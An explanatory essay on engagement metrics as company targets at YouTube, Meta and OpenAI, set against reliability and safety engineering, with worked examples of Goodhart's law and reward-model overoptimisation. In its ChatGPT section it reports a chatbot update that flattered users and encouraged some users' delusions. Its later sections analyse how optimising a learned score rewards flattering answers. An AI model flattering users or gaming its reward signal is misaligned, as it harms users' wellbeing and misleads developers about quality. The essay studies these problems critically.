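# Engagement and growth metrics as company targets, compared with reliability and safety engineering

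## What usage metrics and reliability targets measure

Usage metrics measure what people do with a product, such as how many open it, how often they come back and how long they stay. Reliability targets limit how often a system may fail and for how long. Social networks, video apps and many other consumer technology firms rely largely on usage metrics to guide their decisions. Telephone engineers and spacecraft builders have relied largely on reliability targets and, at their best, would not go on until somebody had explained the last failure. Whoever decides whether a system is good enough to release, or to leave running, may be given either kind of number, though the two measure very different things.

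### Counting users, returns and minutes

Daily active users is the number of different people who use a product on a given day. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp together averaged 3.64 billion daily active users in the third quarter of 2026, 3% more than a year before. Visiting any one of the four apps is enough to be counted, so someone who reads a single WhatsApp message counts as much as someone who scrolls through Instagram for hours.

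This count is partly an estimate, because many people hold several accounts. According to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, the company uses machine-learning models to identify accounts that belong to the same person, calibrates the models against user surveys, and expects an error of about 3%. On 3.64 billion people, that is about 109 million, as large as the year's growth. An error that stays the same from one year to the next mostly drops out of the growth rate, but Meta warns investors that its estimates may show trends that never happened.

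The other usage figures are easier to follow on a small scale. Imagine a drawing app with five users, and the minutes that each of them spends in it over one week:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Omar | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Lena | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
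| Piet | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Daily active users** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The daily figures add up to 16, so the app averages about 2.3 daily active users. It has five weekly active users, meaning people who used it at least once in the seven days. Google's *User stickiness*, a help page for the company's analytics software, explains how to express such counts as ratios. Two of the week's five users opened the app on Sunday, so the ratio for that day is 40%. Firms most often quote the version that divides daily users by 30-day users. If three more people tried the app earlier in the month and gave it up, it has eight monthly active users, and Sunday's ratio is then 25%.

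Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. If four people use a drawing app on Monday and two of them use it again on Tuesday, next-day retention is 50%. If only one of the four uses it the following Monday, seven-day retention is 25%. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a trial on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. Its main metric is next-day retention, which it calls Day-2 retention.

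Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, also uses a measure that combines retention with the daily count. It adds up the daily active users over seven days and divides by the number of different people active in that time. For the drawing app, that is 16 divided by 5, so the average user showed up on 3.2 days of the week. *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024) presents the measure as an estimate of medium- and long-term daily active users, and treats a rise of 0.01% as significant. For a service with 300 million daily users, 0.01% is 30,000 people a day.

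Time spent is the sum of all the entries in the table, which is 255 minutes, or an average of 51 per user. Companies also report this figure to investors. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reported a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook for the third quarter of 2025 in its coverage of Meta's results.

The table doesn't show why people used the app or why they left. Ines may have spent her hour on Wednesday making a picture she is proud of, or trying to recover work the app had lost. Piet may have left after fifteen minutes because he had the one sketch he needed, or because he was disgusted with the app. The log is identical in either case. Usage figures are proxies, which a firm measures in place of what it cares about, and at least some firms distrust them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it doesn't measure the chatbot's success by time spent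 or clicks, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It said it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that the product was useful enough to come back to. Even if Piet left satisfied, he would lower the drawing app's figures for both time spent and return visits.

Software can also be trained to optimize a proxy directly. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes how Kuaishou trained its recommender to shorten the time between a user's visits, with the stated aim of increasing daily active users. The recommender then selects videos to raise retention, without a manager having to read the retention figure and act on it.

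### A/B tests

Firms learn what changes these numbers by running A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users a changed version of a product and compare them with the rest. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes the usual steps. The firm randomly assigns users to a treatment group or a control group, collects usage data for a period fixed in advance, summarizes the data as metrics, and runs a statistical test to see whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. Because assignment is random, other influences on behaviour should balance out between the groups, leaving the change as the explanation for such a difference.

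Suppose the drawing app has grown, and its makers want to test whether an evening notification brings people back. With 100 users in each group and next-day retention near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 14 percentage points, so they would learn almost nothing from the test. With a million users in each group, that margin shrinks to about 0.14 points, because it falls with the square root of the number of users. Large firms can therefore act on effects too small for any single user to notice. Kuaishou gave all its users a new recommendation model after tests in which next-day retention rose by 0.034% and time in the app by 0.135%. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes technology companies running hundreds if not thousands of A/B tests at once, each with millions of users.

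Such a test shows a team quite reliably whether the notification raised retention, but not whether it had effects the team didn't measure. If the notification also wakes people up, the change will still look like a success unless the team also measured sleep.

### Reliability, availability and safety

NASA's reliability standard for spaceflight systems (2017) defines reliability as the probability that an item will do its intended job over a given interval and in given conditions. A reliability figure therefore applies only to that interval and those conditions. A battery that is 99% reliable over a year in a kitchen drawer may be unusable after a week on Mars.

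Availability is the fraction of time a system is working, or uptime divided by uptime plus downtime. If a drawing app's server is down for ten of the 10,080 minutes in a week, its availability is 99.9%. Ten separate one-minute outages would give the same figure, but they would be more likely to interrupt a user who wants to draw for an hour. If outages happen at random, that user has about a 99% chance of an uninterrupted hour with one outage a week, and about a 94% chance with ten.

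Both figures depend on the system's written specification. The NASA standard defines a failure as an inability to perform a "required function within specified limits". It also distinguishes between two questions, "Are we building the system right?" and "Are we building the right system?" A good reliability figure is evidence that the engineers built the system right, but it doesn't show whether they should have built that system to that specification.

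Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online systems engineering reference, quotes the US military's definition of a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event resulting in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention specifications, so a system can meet its specification perfectly and still be hazardous.

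A social app's feed, the endless stream of posts or videos it selects for each user, might be required to show each person whatever is most likely to keep that person watching, and to do so within a fifth of a second at any hour of the day. The feed meets this requirement 99.99% of the time, and most users spend a pleasant half hour on it. A fourteen-year-old who lingers over one dieting video is shown more of them and is still watching at two in the morning. Measured by time spent, that child is one of the firm's best users, and no alarm goes off because the feed is working as specified.

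A large group of US states accused Meta of building infinite scroll, push notifications and recommendation algorithms specifically to maximise how long children stayed on its platforms, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026). Meta denied all wrongdoing and settled in August 2026, so the charge remains an allegation. The settlement sets limits on the time children spend. Its terms, as listed in Kovac's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026), include a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

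*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the craft descended, its legs unfolded and set off spurious signals. The onboard software treated these signals as a landing, as its programmers understood their instructions to require, and shut down the engines too early, causing the craft to crash. The legs and the software had each performed correctly, but the designers had failed to account for how they would interact.

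Dulac and colleagues argue that reliability and safety often conflict. An operator who prevents an accident by ignoring a bad procedure makes the plant safer but is unreliable by the engineering definition. Similarly, a weekend outage makes a social feed less reliable but stops it from keeping children awake.

### The claim, and three reasons to doubt it

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was the research and development arm of AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephone service as a regulated monopoly until 1984. Its engineers designed electronic telephone exchanges to be out of service for no more than a few minutes a year. Toy (1978), in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*, wrote that only the computers in spacecraft and US defence installations required higher availability. That ranking partly explains why NASA is the other organisation people cite for reliability.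 NASA also launches crews on vehicles that cannot be recalled to a workshop for repair, and its failures are public and lead to official inquiries.

People who compare today's technology firms unfavourably with Bell Labs and NASA usually claim that firms that maximise use neglect harms that reliability engineering would have caught. In the strict sense, reliability engineering looks for departures from the specification, so it would have missed a harm like that of the imaginary feed, which met its specification. To cover such harms, the claim has to refer to the wider discipline, which includes the deliberate search for hazards.

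Two methods in the NASA standard show how much the results of an analysis depend on what engineers count as a failure. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start from the parts, work out how each could fail, and trace the consequences upwards. If they applied it to the feed, they would find crashed servers and corrupted data. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work down to everything that could cause it. If the event were "a child loses a night's sleep", they would fairly soon find the rule for choosing videos among the causes, but someone has to choose that event first.

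Money is one serious reason to doubt even this wider reading. Bell Labs was backed by a monopoly. Regulators let the telephone company recover its costs through subscribers' bills, and it could pay for a second processor in every exchange without losing customers to a cheaper rival. If that explains why the exchanges were dependable, firms in competitive markets have less to learn from them. Toy says that cost was "secondary" in designing the processor for the largest exchanges, but the reason he gives is that the processor made up only a small percentage of the whole system's cost, which would also have been true for a competitive firm.

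NASA's own record is another difficulty, because the agency lost two Space Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and all fourteen people aboard them. NASA also had something like a growth target in the number of Shuttle flights per year, which looks much like a company's count of daily active users. According to an earlier analysis of the agency's budget troubles, cited by Dulac and colleagues, flying more missions made it easier for the programme to raise funds but left less time for maintenance and testing.

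Growth-driven firms also run very dependable services, because an app that is offline shows no advertisements. Veiga puts Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $64.6 billion, which comes to nearly half a million dollars a minute. These firms employ reliability engineers and count minutes of downtime, much as the designers of telephone exchanges did. Since they already practise reliability engineering, ignorance of it cannot explain any neglect of harm to users.

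## Choosing what to maximise in a social feed or chatbot

The engineers who keep a social feed online can judge their work by minutes of downtime. Those who choose what the feed shows need a different measure, and managers at YouTube and Facebook gave them targets for increasing usage. OpenAI later did much the same with ChatGPT.

### From revenue to a team's quarterly goal

Suppose the imaginary drawing app now has a million daily users who average 20 minutes a day, and it shows each of them an advertisement every four minutes, for a total of five million advertisements a day. If advertisers pay $4 per thousand, the app earns $20,000 a day. If people stayed 12% longer, they would see 12% more advertisements, and the app would earn another $876,000 a year.

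The owners choose time spent as the company's headline metric instead of revenue, because revenue also depends on advertisers' budgets and the sales staff, which a designer can't control. They set a goal of increasing time spent by 12% over three years, or a little under 1% a quarter, and each team takes on part of that goal.

Someone on a drawing app's notifications team tries an evening reminder. An A/B test shows that it raises time spent by 0.3%, so the company sends it to everyone, and at her next review she can say she delivered almost a third of the quarter's goal. A colleague has spent the same months making the eraser more accurate. People testing it finish their drawings sooner, so time spent drops slightly, and his eraser won't reach all users unless somebody senior argues for it. She is more likely to be promoted, even though nobody at the company decided that reminders matter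 more than erasers.

In a consumer-protection complaint against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) says the company has a financial reason to want longer visits. Advertisers pay each time an advertisement appears on a screen, so more time gives Meta more to sell. Meta disputes that the link is so direct. In August 2026, one of its executives told a Tennessee jury that Instagram doesn't optimise for time spent because doing so would make its advertisements less lucrative (MLex, 2026). That could well be true if people rarely buy anything in their third hour of scrolling. Meta would then have a reason to prefer some minutes to others, though it would still need people to open the app.

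Subscriptions create a slightly different incentive. At a flat price, a firm earns as much from a subscriber who visits once a month as from one who visits every hour, and the hourly visitor costs more to serve. But people tend to cancel subscriptions they have stopped using, so the firm has more reason to track whether they come back than how long they stay.

### YouTube's billion hours a day

Before 2012, YouTube focused on the number of views. A view count goes up whenever somebody starts a video, even if a misleading title drew them in and they leave after five seconds. Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering at the time, wrote in the post *You know what's cool?* that the company had come to think the time people spent watching a video was better evidence of whether they enjoyed it. According to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay on corporate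 goal-setting, Goodrow needed six months to win the argument for watch time, and YouTube launched a recommendation engine built around it in March 2012.

That autumn the chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. According to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, this was ten times the existing figure and about a fifth of all the time people spent watching television. To grow tenfold in four years, watch time had to rise by about 78% a year.

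YouTube managed its four-year goal with objectives and key results (OKRs), in which a team writes down an aim and the numbers it will use to judge whether it has met that aim. Coda's *Best Practices Checklist* describes how YouTube divided the four-year objective into annual ones, with key results for each quarter.

John Doerr, an investor whose book tells the story, said in an interview with ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, that YouTube's aim was hours of watching, "not revenues, not ads". YouTube reached a billion hours a day in 2016, and Goodrow wrote that the milestone represented people's enjoyment of the videos.

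YouTube's watch-time target amounted to more than 100,000 years of viewing every day. YouTube assumed that time spent watching reflected enjoyment, and reaching the target doesn't test that assumption. Someone who falls asleep while videos play for two hours adds as much to the total as someone who watches a two-hour lecture on bridges. Watch time was still a better measure than views, because a video with a misleading title can get many views but very little watch time.

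### Time spent on Facebook and Instagram

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also set goals for the time users spend on its products. In December 2015 he emailed two senior colleagues a list of company goals for 2016, which the Massachusetts complaint quotes. He wanted time spent to rise by 12% over the following three years, and hoped for a 10% rise on Instagram between 2016 and 2021.

According to *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, The Next Web's report on the states' case against Meta, an internal 2016 email gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent". The Massachusetts complaint cites a strategy presentation for 2017 that aimed to increase time spent by American teenagers.

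An internal email of April 2017, also in the complaint, shows how teams pursued such a goal. Staff had compared users whose videos always started automatically with users whose videos never did. Autoplay increased total time for some people, but for others it only replaced time they would have spent on something else. The gains came from people of high-school and college age. The email concluded that Facebook could "grow time spent by personalizing auto-play rules in feed". Someone with a different goal might have asked whether these younger users wanted the videos to start automatically.

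Advertising revenue only indirectly explains Meta's interest in teenagers. Zuckerberg has testified that they bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue. But teenagers become adult users, and an internal warning quoted in the complaint reads, "If we lose the teen foothold in the U.S. we lose the pipeline." A 2020 Meta document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook, according to *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* (Allyn, 2026). Judged by retention alone, these children were among the best users Meta could find, although it doesn't allow children under 13 on its platforms.

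Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that he didn't give his News Feed or Instagram teams goals for increasing the time people spend. In February 2026 he had to defend that statement before a jury in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman accused Instagram and YouTube of getting her hooked as a child. (The jury found both companies liable the following month.) Asked about the 12% goal, he said Meta used to set teams such goals but "we don't do that anymore", according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg has his day in court* (2026). In an earlier deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, quoted in Lee's *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (2026), he had said that time spent was once "one of the major engagement goals" and that the company moved to other metrics starting at some point in 2017.

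If that date is right, what Zuckerberg told Congress in 2021 was true at the time. A 2022 document is harder for him to explain. It lists "milestones" for Instagram in which average daily use rises from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, a 15% increase in three years, compared with the 12% he asked for in 2015. He told the jury that the milestones were not goals but a "gut check" for senior management, according to Reuters' *Meta's Zuckerberg denies at LA trial that Instagram targets kids* (2026). "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see," he said, according to Duffy, Delouya and Miracle's *Takeaways*.

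The milestones alone don't show whether they were forecasts or targets. If Instagram had reached only 43 minutes in 2026, the milestone would have been wrong as a forecast, but if it was a target, the company would have looked for three more minutes.

Other exhibits suggest that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, did aim to increase time spent on the app. In a document described by Duffy and colleagues, he credited short videos with a record amount of time on the app and said his "stretch goal" was to put Instagram on course to overtake TikTok by that measure. Zuckerberg interpreted this as measuring progress against a competitor. Mosseri's 2022 performance review listed his primary goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, with a measurement attached, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. However, California Insider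 also notes that most of the internal documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, which fits Zuckerberg's account that the emphasis changed. It seems likely that Meta stopped giving teams explicit time goals but that its senior managers still cared about time spent.

Zuckerberg's broader defence was that time spent is a "proxy" for value. He argued that people will do something more if it is useful, and that this is different from telling a team to make them do it more. He also asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. The woman's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg accepted that this was possible but said he didn't believe it was the case with Instagram, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*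 (2026). Having conceded that addiction can increase use, he needed evidence other than time spent to show that it doesn't do so on Instagram.

### Meaningful social interactions

In late 2017 Facebook's managers were worried because people were commenting, liking and resharing less, and writing fewer posts of their own. Facebook's teams suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from friends. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) that draws on internal documents, quotes a data scientist who later admitted that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

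Facebook responded with a new metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favour posts that start conversations. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and he cited research that found passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. In memos and training videos, staff gave an earlier fall in engagement as another reason. The two motives are compatible. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," said one employee, combining them in a training video.

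The metric gave each interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to say one is attending an event | 15 or 30 (accounts differ) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least about five different words, so a short insult could qualify. It then multiplied the total by a factor based on how close the people were: 0.5 if they only shared a group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

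In a hypothetical example, a photo of a new baby gets 60 likes and two significant comments from friends, for a score of 120 points. A complaint about a parking ban gets five likes, 12 angry faces and 20 significant comments, also from friends, and scores 665. If all these people were strangers to each other, the complaint would still score about 200, more than the baby photo.

Facebook's staff chose these weights in just over a month, according to another set of internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. The answers depended more on who was interacting than on the kind of interaction. Many people also placed a low value on having their posts reshared, but Facebook still gave a bare reshare five times as many points as a like.

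The staff also drew on experiments in which Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of response. So the weights partly reflected how well an interaction kept people posting, which isn't the same as how much it meant to them. For example, a rude comment that provoked three angry posts would score highly on that measure.

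The change mostly worked by the company's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the drop in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests in August 2018. According to an internal note from November 2019 quoted by Metz, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed also rose. The two accounts of time may not conflict, since people could have spent longer in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook.

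The same period brought several warnings about quality:

- In the summer of 2018, Facebook's repeated surveys found many users who thought their feeds had got worse.
- That autumn the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that his most divisive material was spreading while his other work struggled. One BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race.
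- A memo in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true well beyond BuzzFeed.
- In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from half negative posts to 80% negative, and put this down to the new algorithm.

BuzzFeed wanted to regain lost traffic, and a political party may want to blame an algorithm for its own hostility. The surveys and click data are better evidence because they don't rely on anybody with a grievance. Facebook's own data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured. A company spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that the algorithm caused political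 division in general, but the researchers had made a narrower claim about which posts the feed favoured.

Facebook reacted much faster when the new metric hurt usage. In April 2018 the company found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries and was giving them a mixture of MSI and more video. The memo on outrage came out that November, but Facebook waited until spring 2020 to weaken one of the mechanisms behind the problem, and then only for civic and health posts. "Downstream MSI" ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing it had cut the spread of false content.

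The slower response was partly innocent, because a company can count its Indian users every day but has much more difficulty judging how much outrage is too much. But usage figures also directly influenced the decision. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to all subjects. Her memo said he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier to improve the feed, and protecting the score had become a reason not to change it. In August 2021 the company began expanding tests that gave less weight to whether people would comment on or share political posts.

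From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace what followed in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook cut all the reactions to four likes in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving some reactions less weight or none, but at the last minute the company decided not to distinguish between emotions.

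In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it set the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to the proposal, staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Facebook's data scientists found that after the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. So for most of three years, Facebook had been boosting anger without any measurable benefit. Activity probably held steady partly because people seldom used the angry face. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, or about once for every 147 likes. Removing the boost for long chains of reshares might have reduced activity, and in that case Zuckerberg's condition ensured that Facebook would have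 kept the boost.

Facebook's representatives said the company continually updates its ranking formula in response to research and feedback. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has a team to catch them. He is probably right about exploitation, but that team's proposals could be rejected if they lowered the meaningful social interactions (MSI) score.

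### Return visits to ChatGPT

OpenAI's researchers were used to judging a system by whether its demonstrations impressed people. That began to change after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track the chatbot's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users. Nick Turley, who had come from consumer software companies and later became head of ChatGPT, remembers colleagues objecting, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?"

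The share of users who came back daily or weekly mattered to Turley because his job was to make something people wanted to use. By April 2025 it had become an important measure at OpenAI, and it counted in favour of an update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

That August OpenAI published the statement in which it set aside time and clicks as measures but defended counting return visits. It said it cared more about whether you leave "having done what you came for". It also admitted that the withdrawn update had been too agreeable. OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether someone liked an answer in the moment. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which a company that wanted only to maximise minutes would have little reason to do.

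One advantage of measuring return visits instead of time spent is that the company gains nothing if its chatbot drags out an answer. Someone who gets a recipe in a minute and comes back tomorrow counts as much as someone who chats for six hours. But someone who chats for six hours every night also comes back every day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who did this while ChatGPT encouraged their delusions. Daily return figures would not have distinguished them from some of OpenAI's most satisfied customers.

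The company released a new default model, GPT-5, in the same month as the statement. It flattered people less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside psychiatrists judged it safer than the model it replaced. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could read the company's internal messages. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

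Increasing daily users by 5% in under three months means adding a lot of people when a service has 800 million weekly users. The goal is consistent with the August statement, in which OpenAI said openly that it tracks daily returns, but the company had then treated return visits as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. By October they had become a target. Employees had a deadline for increasing daily users, and they could meet it by making the chatbot more useful or by making it more like the friend some users missed. In the same month, OpenAI announced that customers could choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. A company spokeswoman described the overall aim as "healthy engagement".

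OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe. Zuckerberg told the jury something similar about Instagram, and the same objection applies, since people also pay for things they can't stop using. But a monthly fee removes the reason to prolong a conversation. If a chatbot makes its money from ads instead, each extra question is another chance to show one, so its makers, like the drawing app's, have a reason to want longer visits as well as more of them.

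Neither business model makes it easy to measure whether people did what they came for. One of OpenAI's examples is a person who wants to understand some lab results. The company could ask a sample of such people, a week later, whether the explanation had proved correct when they saw their doctor. That would be slower and more expensive than counting who came back, and some people wouldn't answer.

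## Working out when a metric stops tracking quality

A metric such as return visits to ChatGPT can be good evidence of quality but a bad target, because people trying to raise it may find ways that have little to do with quality. This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that an observed statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first.

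### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a measure contains noise. Suppose the makers of the imaginary drawing app test 100 welcome screens and keep the one with the highest next-day retention. The winning screen is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky sample of users, so retention will fall a little once everybody sees it. This happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, points out that it is also the easiest failure to correct. The makers can estimate how much of a winning screen's lead is typically luck and subtract that amount.

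In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks outside it. Among people who use a drawing app for five to 40 minutes a day, those who stay longer may well enjoy it more. If the firm keeps pushing for more time, some users will end up staying for six hours, and the firm has no reason to expect the same pattern among them. This failure is harder to foresee than bad luck with a sample, because all the earlier data came from ordinary users.

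Causal Goodhart happens when a team mistakes a correlation for a cause. Suppose people who upload a profile picture return to a drawing app more often, so the team makes the picture compulsory. The number of pictures rises sharply, but visits stay the same, because the users who had chosen to upload pictures were already keen on the app. An A/B test that counted visits would reveal the mistake.

The adversarial kind occurs only when other people have goals of their own. If the app promotes drawings that get many comments, some artists will draw a horse with five legs so that strangers comment on the mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. AI developers competing for a place on a public leaderboard face a similar temptation.

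These failures often occur together. Facebook's points for comments probably had at least two of them, since a comment was never a precise sign of a meaningful interaction, and publishers had a reason to provoke more comments.

### Choosing the best of 100 versions

Suppose a company has built 100 versions of a chatbot and will release the one that brings the most people back. Each version has a usefulness, Q, and a level of flattery, F, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People return for both usefulness and flattery, so the company's score is P = Q + F. The benefit to users is W = Q − cF, where c is the harm from a unit of flattery relative to the good from a unit of usefulness.

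The scores also form a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.55. Because usefulness and flattery vary equally, each accounts for half of that on average, or about 1.77.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that, for normal distributions, the share of a high score that comes from true quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the standard deviation of flattery across the versions were half that of usefulness, usefulness would account for 80% of the winner's lead.

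With equal halves, the users' benefit is 1.77 × (1 − c). If c is 0.5, they gain about 0.89 compared with a version picked at random. If c is 1.5, they lose about 0.89, and the company would have served them better by drawing a version from a hat. Testing more versions increases the effect in both cases:

| Versions tested | Winner's score | Users' benefit if c = 0.5 | Users' benefit if c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
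| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 1.36 | −1.36 |

The company sees only the score, which is the same whether its users gain or lose.

In this example, more testing never turns a gain into a loss, partly because flattery and usefulness both follow a bell curve, which makes extreme flattery as rare as extreme usefulness. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers measures whose errors have heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common. If those tails are also heavier than the goal's, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the top scores.

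A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a score can be useful at first and harmful later. A system gives one of three answers:

| Answer | How often it occurs | True quality | Spurious appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad but appealing | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

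The score is 60% quality and 40% appeal. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If the system generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average quality rises to 0.84, because the good answer usually scores higher than the mediocre one. If it generates 100, average quality falls to 0.47, because the bad answer appears at least once 87% of the time and gets the highest score whenever it appears. Someone who checked the score on a few ordinary answers would have had good reason to trust it.

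### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second program that has learned from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Human choices are expensive to collect, so the researchers replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models, either by further training or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

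When the researchers kept the best of many answers, the gold score R followed the formula R = d(α − βd). Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original chatbot would usually produce, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 2 when d is 2 and returns to 0 when d is 4. The researchers chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

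Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant, since optimisation leads to answers unlike any the small model was trained on. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. The experiment didn't cover adversarial behaviour, because the chatbots of 2022 weren't capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately. It also left out any gap between what people choose and what they really want. If people prefer flattering answers, a gold model trained on their choices will give those answers higher scores, even when they leave users worse off.

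Researchers have since found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as in 2022, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fits some of their results almost as well. They compare the task to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy information, much like choosing among the 100 chatbots. They haven't yet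 tested their rule on human preferences.

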